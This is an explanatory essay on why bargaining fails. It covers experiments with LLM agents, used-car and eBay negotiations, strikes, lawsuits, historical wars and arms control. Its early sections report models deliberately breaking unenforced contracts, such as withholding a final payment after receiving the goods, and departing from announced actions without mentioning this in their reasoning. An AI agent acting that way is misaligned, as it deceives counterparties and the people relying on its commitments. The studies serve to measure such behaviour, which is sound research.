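Experiments with AI agents have different limits, but they can include bargainers that make very few mistakes. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a commitment problem that economists call hold-up. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer. This raises the machine's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else has a use for it. If the seller adapts it and the buyer pays $10,000, the seller makes $2,000 and the buyer gains $12,000. Both do better than if the seller had sold the machine unadapted for almost nothing.

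The buyer names the price after the seller has spent $8,000 adapting the machine. If the buyer then offers $1,000, the seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the machine.

One remedy is to give the buyer an option to buy the machine for $15,000. If that is the only way to buy it, the buyer will use the option on an adapted machine and the seller will make $7,000. If the buyer can ignore the option and make a new offer, the option should give the seller no protection.

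The economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested these rules on people. Yao and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which played both roles. The table shows how often the seller invested.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option that the buyer can ignore | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option as the only route to a sale | 90.9% | 100% |

The AI agents behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference, and neither did describing the rules in plain language without formulas. Across all the versions, including some with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to invest without a contract that protected them, and only two did. One of the two, a DeepSeek seller, expected to receive the machine's full value, but the buyer offered $1,000.

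The sellers had good reason to be pessimistic. When Yao and colleagues told new buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the machine, none offered more than $1,000. Opus buyers that continued a conversation from an earlier game sometimes offered more, but their offers covered the cost of adapting the machine in only 14 of 128 cases.

The agents responded to the payoffs rather than just repeating a rule that options protect investment. When Yao and colleagues changed the prices so that adapting the machine would lower the seller's profit, only one of 185 sellers adapted it. When the seller could name the price, every seller adapted the machine without a contract. In that case, giving the buyer an option discouraged investment, because the buyer could take an adapted machine for $15,000 instead of paying about $22,000. The seller would then make $7,000 by adapting the machine, but about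 $10,000 by selling it as it was.

These failures are structural. Two agents that understood the game gave up a $4,000 gain each time, while many people invested anyway and gave the pair a chance to share it. The results for people came from a separate study, so the comparison is inexact. The AI agents also played only once and could not exchange messages, so they had no way to build trust or a reputation.

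### Contracts that agents could break

In longer dealings, agents may keep part of an agreement and break the rest. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate contracts between a caterer and a customer. The contracts ran for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks, and no court could enforce the contracts.

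To measure how reliably the models honoured contracts, the experiment paired each with a program that kept to the contract until the other side broke it. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42 percent of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29 percent and Gemini in 16 percent.

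Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce the breaches, so the contracts were not too hard. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of suppliers'. Once the last delivery has arrived, any customer that cares only about its own profit has no reason to pay. Competence does not remove this incentive, and it may help an agent notice the chance to withhold payment.

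Breaches fell to between 3 and 13 percent when the prompt forbade agents to break the contract first, stated that the parties would deal with each other again, or did both. But the agents also earned less, particularly as suppliers. A company that wants the highest profit from each deal may therefore have little reason to give its agent such an instruction, unless customers can tell which agents have received it.

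Agents also break promises that they did not choose to make. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six well-known games. Each model learned which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then privately chose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. Most of the models usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

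This figure overstates bad faith. The experimenters had assigned the announcements, so a model might not have regarded them as its own promises. Some departures also helped the departing player without hurting the group. For example, if everyone has announced that they will go to a bar that is pleasant only when half empty, everyone benefits if someone stays at home. The experiment does show that an announcement alone is weak evidence of what these models will do.

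### Binding contracts and missed bargains

If broken promises are the obstacle, binding contracts should help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small board of coloured squares. Players paid for each move with a chip of the square's colour, and one player had mostly red chips while the other had mostly blue. They could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B each played against a copy of itself.

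Without binding contracts, players failed to make 32 percent of the promised payments when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. The two players together earned an average of 77 percent of the highest possible total. When they could first negotiate a contract that a computer program carried out automatically, they earned 89 percent.

On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with an automatic contract, and 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted on each turn. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer extra trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already gave them enough.

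Players also missed some deals for reasons unrelated to trust. On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and score 70 points, while the other would score nothing without help. Together they could score 140, so some deals would have given the stronger player more than 70 and the weaker one more than zero. Without contracts, no model found such a deal. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Many of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares, although the stronger player could have asked for more. Even with binding deals, the players still struggled to find one that benefited both.

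An agent's success in negotiation cannot be judged by how often it reaches a deal, because agents can also agree when they should walk away. In the catering experiment, they signed a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 percent of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides. Most of these contracts were signed when prices, spoilage and deliveries were very unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better.

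In another supply-chain experiment, by Liang and Xu, only one side knew the level of demand. Yao and colleagues report that, despite this private information, the agents almost always reached a deal, but took longer than perfectly rational bargainers would have. Language models might also help people who want to keep their priorities private. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a confidential model mediates between two people and proposes a replacement for their deal, which takes effect only if both accept.

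### Failing with everything in common

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tried to separate poor coordination from poor individual reasoning. Two agents drew on a common stock of resources for their own projects. Each could send up to five messages per round before both chose what to buy. If together they took more of any resource than was available, neither earned anything. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and each could find the best allocation when it worked alone with full information.

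In pairs, they reached the best joint result much less often, in 70 percent of rounds when their projects were fully compatible and 33 percent when the projects conflicted most. Talking helped even though the messages were not binding. Without it, the figures were 40 and 7.5 percent. Such messages can help when both parties want to avoid taking the same thing.

Another language model reviewed the transcripts and judged that agents abandoned a stated agreement in 17 percent of all rounds and in 42 percent of the rounds in which they took too much. Sometimes an agent saw a more profitable option and took it, which may be ordinary cheating. Sometimes it worked out a new plan from scratch without mentioning the one it had just proposed, which looks like a failure to keep track of the conversation. Yao, Zou and Hawkins acknowledge that they have not fully separated the two.

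Another test removed the private information for one pair of models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, by showing each agent the other's projects from the start. The agents took too much less frequently, and the pair's earnings rose from 80 to 85 percent of the maximum. But the pair found the best result no more often, and it abandoned agreements almost as often as before (14 percent of rounds instead of 15). It also became more likely to stick with a plan that was only adequate.

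Failures of competence are clearest when agents have no reason to cheat. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, working on its own copy but able to message its partner. The features were compatible, but both agents failed if their work could not be combined. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. In a test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four.

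Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find out why. In 42 percent, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but acted as if that work would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 percent, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

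The task was harder because neither agent could see the other's work. But perfect reasoners could have used the messages to agree on a plan, and neither would have gained by breaking it. Better models could therefore remove this kind of failure without any change in the rules. This may already be happening, since developers have released much more capable models since Khatua and colleagues published their results in January 2026. The hold-up experiment used some of those newer models, and the agents' skill did not help them cooperate.

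## Records of negotiations over prices, wages and lawsuits

In an experiment, the researcher can set what a deal is worth to each side. In a real sale, only the buyer knows the most they would pay, and only the seller knows the least they would accept. If they fail to agree, an outsider can't tell whether any price would have suited both. Economists therefore try to infer each side's limit from the offers it made and rejected.

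Sales, wage contracts and legal settlements are useful for studying the effects of hidden information because courts enforce them. A car buyer who signs a contract has little reason to fear that the seller will take the money and keep the car. Court enforcement removes most of the commitment problems that make wars hard to interpret.

### Used cars

About 15 million used cars a year pass through American wholesale auction houses, where dealers buy from other dealers and from banks, manufacturers and rental companies. The seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price, and dealers bid until only one remains. If the last bid is below the reserve, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller. The auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, end the talks or ask for more. If the seller asks for more, the auction house carries offers back and forth, usually with two or three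 hours between calls.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) examines about 265,000 attempts to sell a car between 2007 and 2010. The records include offers from failed negotiations, which most price data leave out.

The auctions provide evidence of how much buyers value the cars. Suppose that two dealers bid for every car and that the bidding stops below $6,000 in 75 percent of auctions. Bidding passes $6,000 only if both dealers value the car at more than that, so both must do so in the other 25 percent. If their values are independent, each dealer values the car above $6,000 half the time. Applying the same reasoning to the actual prices and numbers of bidders gives the full distribution of buyers' values.

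A seller's response to the last bid gives some indication of how much the seller values the car. A seller who accepts $6,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who ends the talks values it at no less. A seller who asks for more could value it above or below the bid. The responses therefore give a range for the share of sellers who would gain by accepting. When the bidding stopped $1,000 below the level that a car's features would predict, that share was between 56 and 80 percent. The secret reserves narrow the range a little, because a sensible seller does not set a reserve below what the car is worth to them.

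These are reservation values, so they already account for the chance of a better deal elsewhere. Larsen's method also assumes that bargainers are somewhat rational. If a seller ends the talks at once because a bid annoyed them, the method treats the car as worth more to that seller than the bid, so it may count some irrational failures as deadlocks.

When dealers were selling, bargaining failed about 35 percent of the time. In 17.2 to 22.5 percent of all negotiations with dealers, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they failed to agree, so at least about half of the failures were missed deals. The share was similar for banks, rental companies and other large sellers, at 19.9 to 23.5 percent. Across both groups, missed deals lost 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019) estimates this loss at several hundred dollars to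 more than $1,000 per car, compared with about $300 in auction fees.

### How much of the loss hidden information explains

According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, some loss is unavoidable when neither side knows the other's value. Larsen mainly asked whether the actual loss was larger than this unavoidable amount.

Bargaining results can be plotted on a graph with the seller's average gain on the horizontal axis and the buyer's on the vertical axis. If every worthwhile sale took place, the two sides could split the full gain in any proportion, so the possible results would form a straight line sloping down from one axis to the other. A second line, closer to the origin, shows the most that any bargaining procedure could achieve when neither side knows how much the other values the item. Economists call these lines efficient frontiers. In the used-car market, the two lines nearly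 touch, and the actual result is closer to the origin than either.

For cars sold by dealers, Larsen estimates the following averages per negotiation. They are ranges because he can estimate sellers' values only within bounds.

| | Combined gain | Share of negotiations ending in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale happens | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Best procedure when values are private | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
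| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

When Larsen compares the procedures using the same seller values, private information makes a loss of only $9 to $59 per negotiation unavoidable. Actual bargaining loses a further $377 to $1,123. In the earlier example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best procedure wasted 16 percent of the gains. Here the best procedure would waste about 2 percent at most, because at least 80 percent of sellers value their car less than a typical buyer does, so most pairs have plenty to gain from a sale.

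Even the best bargaining procedure would miss a worthwhile sale in 3 to 13 percent of negotiations, so private information may account for a fair share of missed deals. But that procedure would miss only sales in which the two sides value the car almost equally. Real dealers also miss sales that would have been worth a lot to them.

The auction seems to help by finding a buyer who wants the car. Larsen estimates that if sellers had to bargain with a randomly chosen dealer instead of the highest bidder, they would waste 39 to 45 percent of the possible gains.

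### Why dealers do worse than they could

Larsen notes that private information matters, since two dealers who knew each other's values would have much less trouble agreeing. But he finds that dealers lose more than private information makes unavoidable.

Buyers and sellers may be stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose the bidding stops at $6,000, the seller would take $6,500 and the buyer would pay $7,000. A price of $6,750 would suit both. But if sellers expect buyers to turn down every counter-offer, they will not make any, and buyers will never have to show whether they would refuse. Larsen gives this as one of many equilibria that the rules allow. In the dealers' records, sellers made a counter-offer about 15 percent of the time, and fewer than a quarter of those negotiations ended in a sale. That fits the explanation, but sellers who ask for more may also value their cars more highly.

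Taking turns may also be a poor way to bargain, even in its best equilibrium. A dealer who has heard the other side's offer may be less willing to reveal their value than one who has to speak first. The theoretically best procedure avoids this but would be hard to run, because the auction house and all the dealers would need to know how values are distributed, and the dealers would have to believe that reporting their values honestly was in their interest.

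A much simpler rule, letting the seller name one final price, would come close to the best procedure, with a combined gain of between $2,344 and $4,999. Buyers would have good reason to object, because their average gain would fall from more than $800 to between $474 and $649. The seller would also have to stick to the price, since a buyer who expected a lower one later would refuse the first offer. Courts will enforce a sale but usually not a promise to stop haggling, so one commitment problem remains.

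Haggling also has advantages over final offers. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2022) compared what buyers and sellers gained by haggling with what they would have gained if one side had made a single final offer. The comparison covered only cars sold by large institutions. On a scale where 0 percent is a side's gain when the other side makes the offer and 100 percent is its gain when it makes the offer itself, buyers averaged 64 percent and sellers 62 percent. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer would give each side 50 percent, so both did better by haggling.

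### Second-hand phones and games consoles

Unlike car dealers, many people on eBay do not bargain for a living. Sellers there can post a price and invite buyers to offer less. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) studies eBay bargaining from June 2012 to May 2013, when each side could make up to three offers and the buyer could pay the posted price at any time.

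Freyberger and Larsen studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products. For the median product, at least 37 percent of worthwhile deals failed, and this minimum ranged from 18 to 54 percent across products. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, gives the same median. In an earlier version (Freyberger and Larsen, 2023), which used 14,557 negotiations over 44 products, the median was 35 percent and the range was 13 to 53 percent.

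The used-car dealers missed at least 21 percent of the deals that would have benefited both sides. In a laboratory experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, people missed 46 percent of such deals when they could not talk to each other and 15 percent when they could.

There was no auction to show what the eBay buyers would pay, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how people behave:

- Nobody offers or accepts a price that is worse for them than no deal, or walks away from a price that is better.
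- Among buyers who see the same posted price, those who open with a higher offer value the item at least as much as those who open lower.
- When the posted price is the same, a higher opening offer also means that the two sides have at least as much to gain from a deal.

Most of the result depends on the last assumption. Suppose two sellers each post a price of $300. One buyer opens with $200 and reaches a deal, and another opens with $290 and does not. The assumption implies that the second pair missed a deal, since they had at least as much to gain as the first. But the second seller may have been unwilling to accept less than $295.

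Freyberger and Larsen also tried a weaker assumption, that a deal is more likely to be worthwhile when the opening offer is higher, and the evidence of missed deals almost disappeared. For one popular phone, 27.6 percent of negotiations ended in a sale. The stronger assumption implies that at least 50.8 percent were worthwhile, so at least 46 percent of the worthwhile deals failed. The weaker one implies only that at least 27 percent were worthwhile, so it is possible that no worthwhile deal failed.

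They prefer the stronger assumption because it is informative and never led to contradictory estimates. An even stronger one, that sellers who post higher prices always value the item more, did. The lack of contradictions gives their choice some support, but an assumption can be wrong without contradicting the data. The estimates also count missed deals without measuring what they were worth. Some may have mattered little, since a buyer who fails to get one phone may find another the next day at almost the same price.

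### Mistakes or deliberate risks

eBay sellers can secretly set two thresholds, so that the site automatically accepts any offer above one and declines any offer below the other. In the 2023 version of the study, the minimum share of missed deals was ten percentage points lower when sellers did this. Thresholds might stop a seller from rejecting a decent offer in haste or irritation, which would be an irrational obstacle. But sellers who use them may simply be keener to sell. A lower minimum also does not prove that the true share was lower.

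The minimum was about four percentage points higher for buyers with more experience and three points higher for sellers with more reviews. If mistakes caused most of the failures, practice should have reduced them. Freyberger and Larsen suggest that experienced people may be better at pushing for a good price and lose some deals as a result, which would be another example of the risk-return trade-off.

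Larsen, Carol Lu and Anthony Zhang found that skilled mediators at the used-car auctions substantially reduced the number of missed deals. Mediators may correct mistakes or lead both sides to expect a serious answer to a counter-offer, though each side still has a reason to hide how much the car is worth to it.

Poor procedures and low expectations seem to explain much of the dealers' loss better than error does. These obstacles are structural, because an individual dealer cannot change the customs of a market by reasoning better. This explanation is less convincing for eBay, where many people bargain only occasionally. Neither study measures mistakes directly, and both rest on the assumption that people don't make the most obvious ones.

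### Strikes

In a wage dispute, the firm usually knows more about its profits than the union does. The economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson argued in a 1993 survey, *Bargaining with Private Information*, that a firm's willingness to endure a strike may be the only convincing evidence that it cannot pay a high wage.

For example, suppose a contract will last 100 weeks and the union demands $30 an hour, but will settle for $29 after a ten-week strike. A prosperous firm earns $40 from each hour of work before paying wages. If it agrees at once, it keeps $10 an hour for 100 weeks. If it waits, it keeps $11 an hour for 90 weeks, which is slightly less in total, so it agrees. A struggling firm that earns only $29.50 an hour would lose money at the higher wage, so it accepts the strike. The union can expect more in wages by starting at $30 than by asking for $29 immediately if it thinks the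 chance that the firm is prosperous is at least about three in four. This assumes that the union can hold to its schedule of demands.

Models of this kind predict lower wages after longer strikes, and more strikes where the union is less certain about the firm's profits. The evidence for the first prediction is weak. David Card's *Strikes and Wages* (1990), which used Canadian contracts, found no systematic relationship between wages and strikes. In American data, Gramm (1984) found that wages rose with the length of the strike, while McConnell (1987) found that they fell, but only slightly. The second prediction has some support, since Herrington (1988) found more strikes at firms whose sales varied more.

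Card also found that strikes became less likely when unemployment rose and more likely when an industry's selling prices rose. A model of hidden profits does not obviously explain this. Workers may be more willing to strike when other jobs are easy to find and the firm has more to share.

Card's result counts against the idea that unions use strikes to find out what firms can afford, but it does not rule out every kind of hidden information. In the earlier example of the rug, each side waited for the other to give in, and the length of the wait revealed little about which side would give in or at what price. If strikes work like that, there is no reason to expect longer strikes to end in lower wages.

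### Lawsuits

Two explanations of why some lawsuits go to trial lead to different predictions about who will win. In one, the defendant has private information. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Half of such doctors were careless and would lose 80 percent of the time, while the other half were careful and would lose 20 percent. Only the doctor knows which kind they are. A careless doctor will pay up to $90,000 to avoid a trial, and a careful one up to $30,000.

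The patient could demand $30,000, which both careless and careful doctors would pay. If the patient demands $90,000, careless doctors pay, but careful ones go to trial, where the patient expects to win $20,000 on average and spend $10,000 on costs. The higher demand yields an average of $50,000, so the patient chooses it. Because only careful doctors go to trial, patients win 20 percent of trials, although they would have won half of all cases if every case had been tried.

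The other explanation is that both sides have the same evidence, but each is so confident of winning that they cannot settle. Such disagreements are most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that plaintiffs should therefore win roughly half of the cases that reach trial, if both sides have similar amounts at stake.

Win rates at trial are not enough to show whether private information prevents settlement. Patients lose most malpractice trials in the United States, which seems to support that explanation, but the stakes are often unequal, and this could produce the same pattern. A doctor who fears for their reputation may settle every case they could easily lose, so that mainly weak claims reach a jury even if neither side is hiding anything.

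Economists have used both explanations for medical malpractice disputes. As Larsen notes, Holger Sieg (2000) assumed that one side has private information, while Yasutora Watanabe (2009) and Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang (2018) assumed that both sides know the same facts but start with different beliefs about who will win. Whether such a difference in beliefs is an irrational obstacle depends on whether rational parties can start with different beliefs.

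Optimism is the more convincing explanation for disputes that remain unsettled late in a case. American courts require the two sides to exchange documents and let each other question witnesses before trial. This should remove much of the private information about what happened, but not the self-serving bias found in the experiments on the Texas motorcycle case.

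## Historical wars and arms control talks

Before a war, each side has to guess what the other knows and wants, because no court makes governments exchange documents. Decades later, historians can often read both governments' records. For some wars, these include private estimates of who would win and discussions of what to hide from the enemy.

### Russia and Japan, 1904

In 1903, Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions. According to Fearon, the Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would divert resources they needed more elsewhere. But they were almost certain they would win and thought Japan would not dare to attack. Most European observers also expected Russia to win. When Japan's leaders decided on war on 4 February 1904, their chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning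 at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately.

Japan expected even odds. If the Russians put their own chances at 90 percent, no division of the prize would have satisfied both sides unless their combined losses from the war were going to exceed 40 percent of the prize's value.

The Japanese had better information. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army, which had fought little. If they had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have been more convincing, but it would have helped Russia prepare. The chief of staff's estimate of even odds depended on striking at once, so proving Japan's strength this way would have lowered its chances of winning.

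Britain, a recent ally of Japan, had a better idea of Japanese strength than the other European powers did, which supports the view that secrecy caused much of the disagreement. But many Russians also looked down on the Japanese army, and if this contempt led their staff to ignore good reports, the obstacle was partly irrational. The historian Ian Nish suggests that Japanese secrecy may itself have encouraged the contempt, so the two causes are hard to separate.

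### July 1914

Early in July 1914, Germany secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plan to crush Serbia. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his country would not stand for threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was cheap talk, because a Russian government that meant to back down would have said much the same thing.

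The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hid his intentions, because if Germany looked like the aggressor, he might lose the support of the Social Democrats and turn British opinion further against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

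These documents show that leaders hid their intentions and discounted each other's warnings, but not that Germany would have held back if it had believed the warnings. An important school of historians, following Fritz Fischer, argues that German leaders wanted the war. German generals also feared that rearmament would make Russia much stronger by about 1917. If that fear was decisive, the obstacle was a commitment problem, and a clearer warning from Grey might not have prevented the war.

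### Europe, 1939

Powell argues that the events before the Second World War were the opposite of what an explanation based on missing information would predict. Britain and France were still unsure how much Hitler wanted when they let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in September 1938. They became less willing to concede after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and they declared war that September, after Germany invaded Poland.

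This is a strong objection to the idea that Britain fought because it did not know what would satisfy Hitler. It is weaker against another common explanation of the war, that Hitler did not know whether Britain and France would fight. But that uncertainty ended when they declared war. In October, after conquering Poland, Hitler publicly proposed peace, and both governments refused. They had no reason to think he would keep a new agreement any longer than the last one. Even if Hitler's misjudgement helped start the war, a commitment problem better explains why it continued.

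### Japan, 1941

In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil supply. Kai Quek, who ran the laboratory experiments on shifting power, compared the records of Japan's top-level conferences before and after the embargo. In his reading, the prospect of growing weaker became central to the case for war only after the oil stopped.

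On 6 September 1941, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if talks had made no progress by early October. On 5 November, they extended the deadline to the end of the month. General Tojo, the prime minister, warned that day that the armed forces would have no oil in two years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Quek concludes that a fast shift in power leaves less time for diplomacy. A country that expects to decline over twenty years can negotiate for two of them and still be able to fight if the talks fail. Japan was using up the fuel it would need for a war, so every month of talks left it less able to fight if they failed.

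The United States could have reversed the policy that caused the shift in power, so the two governments could in principle have traded oil for a Japanese withdrawal. One reason they did not may be that the United States could have stopped the oil again later, when Japan was weaker. Japan's army also did not want to leave China. Fearon notes that some blame the war on Japanese leaders who underestimated how long the United States would be willing to fight. The conference records are good evidence that Japan's leaders feared decline, but not that this fear alone would have led to war.

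### How long wars last

*Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) compares 103 wars between states from the past two centuries, because looking at one war at a time cannot show how common each obstacle is. The median war lasted 120 days and killed 8,600 people in battle. A few enormous wars raise the averages to 419 days and about 243,000 deaths. In the table, a war is long if it lasted more than a year and intense if deaths accumulated quickly.

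| Kind of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, less intense | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Short, intense | 29% | 3% | Russo-Finnish, Persian Gulf |
| Long, less intense | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish |
| Long, intense | 10% | 86% | World Wars, Iran–Iraq |

Weisiger argues that different causes produce wars of different lengths. If two states fight because both are too optimistic, battles soon prove at least one of them wrong. In 1866, Prussia and Austria fought over which would dominate Germany. A single battle, at Königgrätz, settled the question, and the war ended less than two months after it began. But a state fighting to prevent its own decline still has a reason to fight after losing a battle, because it needs a victory large enough to stop its rival from rising.

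Such wars can become even harder to end when the country under attack had no hostile plans, because it does not believe that its attacker acted out of fear. It concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, so it may demand unconditional surrender. Weisiger finds this pattern in some of the worst wars in history.

To test the argument, he measured how much the balance of power had shifted in the ten years before each war, using figures for armed forces, military spending, population, iron and steel production, and energy use. Wars that followed larger shifts tended to last longer and to involve more deaths and higher government spending. By his estimates, a war that followed a shift one standard deviation above average was 25 to 29 percent less likely to end on any given day. Wars with more intense fighting ended sooner, as the optimism account predicts.

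The measure is rough. It is low for the Crimean War because Russia had not yet taken Constantinople, and Britain feared what Russia would gain by doing so. It is high for the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although Weisiger finds no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The test of optimism is also indirect, since it uses the rate of deaths rather than what leaders expected.

Weisiger's tests concern how long wars last, not why they begin. All 103 cases are wars, so they cannot show how often power shifts peacefully. Around 1900, for example, the United States was overtaking Britain without a war between them.

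The way wars end also fits the idea that fighting is a form of bargaining. Only 28 of the 103 wars ended with one side unable to fight on. In the rest, both sides could have continued but stopped, often after negotiating terms.

### Which documents would tell the causes apart

Misperception is the main alternative to the structural explanations. Blainey attributed nations' disagreements about their relative strength to moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. If a government made this kind of mistake, its own files should contain evidence of it, such as an accurate intelligence report that a minister dismissed or a forecast that nobody revised after bad news. If hidden information was the cause, the accurate report should be in the other side's files, along with a reason for keeping it secret. The Japanese papers from 1904 fit the hidden-information explanation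 quite well.

If a commitment problem prevented agreement, the records would instead show leaders discussing an offer they considered good enough for the present and rejecting it because of what the other side could demand later. If they rejected an offer because its immediate terms were too poor, fear of the future did not stop them. Records that show only a general fear of decline are not enough to tell whether a commitment problem was the cause.

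Another explanation is that leaders start wars because the harm falls on other people. Documents in which leaders discuss elections, unrest or their own survival in office can help test this. The strongest evidence would be a record of an adviser warning that a settlement was better for the country and being told that it would bring down the government. Weisiger's finding that wars ended sooner when the losing side was more democratic indirectly supports this explanation. He estimates that a war with a fully democratic loser was about 2.4 times as likely to end on any given day as one with a fully autocratic loser. This may be because voters can remove a leader who prolongs a lost war, but losing democracies may also differ from losing autocracies in other ways.

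Fearon argues that nationalism made it harder for governments of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade territory than it had been for earlier rulers. Nationalism can have this effect in two ways. A leader may personally regard a province as too precious to trade, a preference that itself narrows the bargaining range, or may be willing to divide the province but fear the public's reaction. Private letters could show which was the case, while speeches would look the same in both.

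Historians who know the outcome can misread even good documents. Russia's confidence before the war of 1904–5 now looks foolish because Japan won, but most outside observers had shared it. Historians have also studied July 1914 much more closely than crises that ended peacefully. Leaders probably bluffed, hid their plans and feared decline in many of those crises too. To know how much bluffing, secrecy and fear of decline raise the risk of war, we would need to know how often they were present in crises that ended peacefully.

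### Why arms control is rare

Armies are expensive even in peacetime. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on them in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Two rivals that each pay for a hundred missiles may end up no safer than if neither had bought any. Yet rivals rarely agree to avoid this expense.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation for the rarity of arms control. A government cannot directly show how determined it is, but it can open its factories and bases to show that it is not building weapons. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why governments so seldom agree to enough inspection.

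One explanation for why arms control talks fail is that inspections can reveal too much. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. For a deal to work, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking or starting an arms race.

Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 and that an arms race would leave each of them with 30. They agree not to arm and to take 50 each, and A may inspect B. If B cheats, it ends up with 80 if A misses it and 20 if A catches it. Let t be the probability that inspectors catch B if it cheats. Cheating is worth 80 − 60t to B on average, so B will keep the deal only if t is at least one half.

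Now suppose that what the inspectors learn makes an attack worth 30 + 50t to A. A will keep the deal only if t is at most 0.4, so no level of inspection can catch enough cheating without leading A to attack. Changing the split does not help. If B got 60, inspectors would need to catch only one third of cheating, but A would get 40 and would prefer to attack once t exceeded 0.2.

If inspections revealed less, so that an attack was worth only 30 + 20t, the even split would work whenever t was at least one half. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that if inspections had no military side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

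The trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets is worst for weapons that are small, quick to build or easy to mistake for civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse in secretive countries and at sites that hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Building the bombs is quick and could be done at many military bases, so checking for it would expose much more.

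A state can sometimes monitor a rival's weapons without the rival's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. But a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, and Britain refused them. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that stocks of some war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The British also feared that if France saw how weak they were, it would stop trusting their promise to defend it.

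### Iraq, 1990–2003

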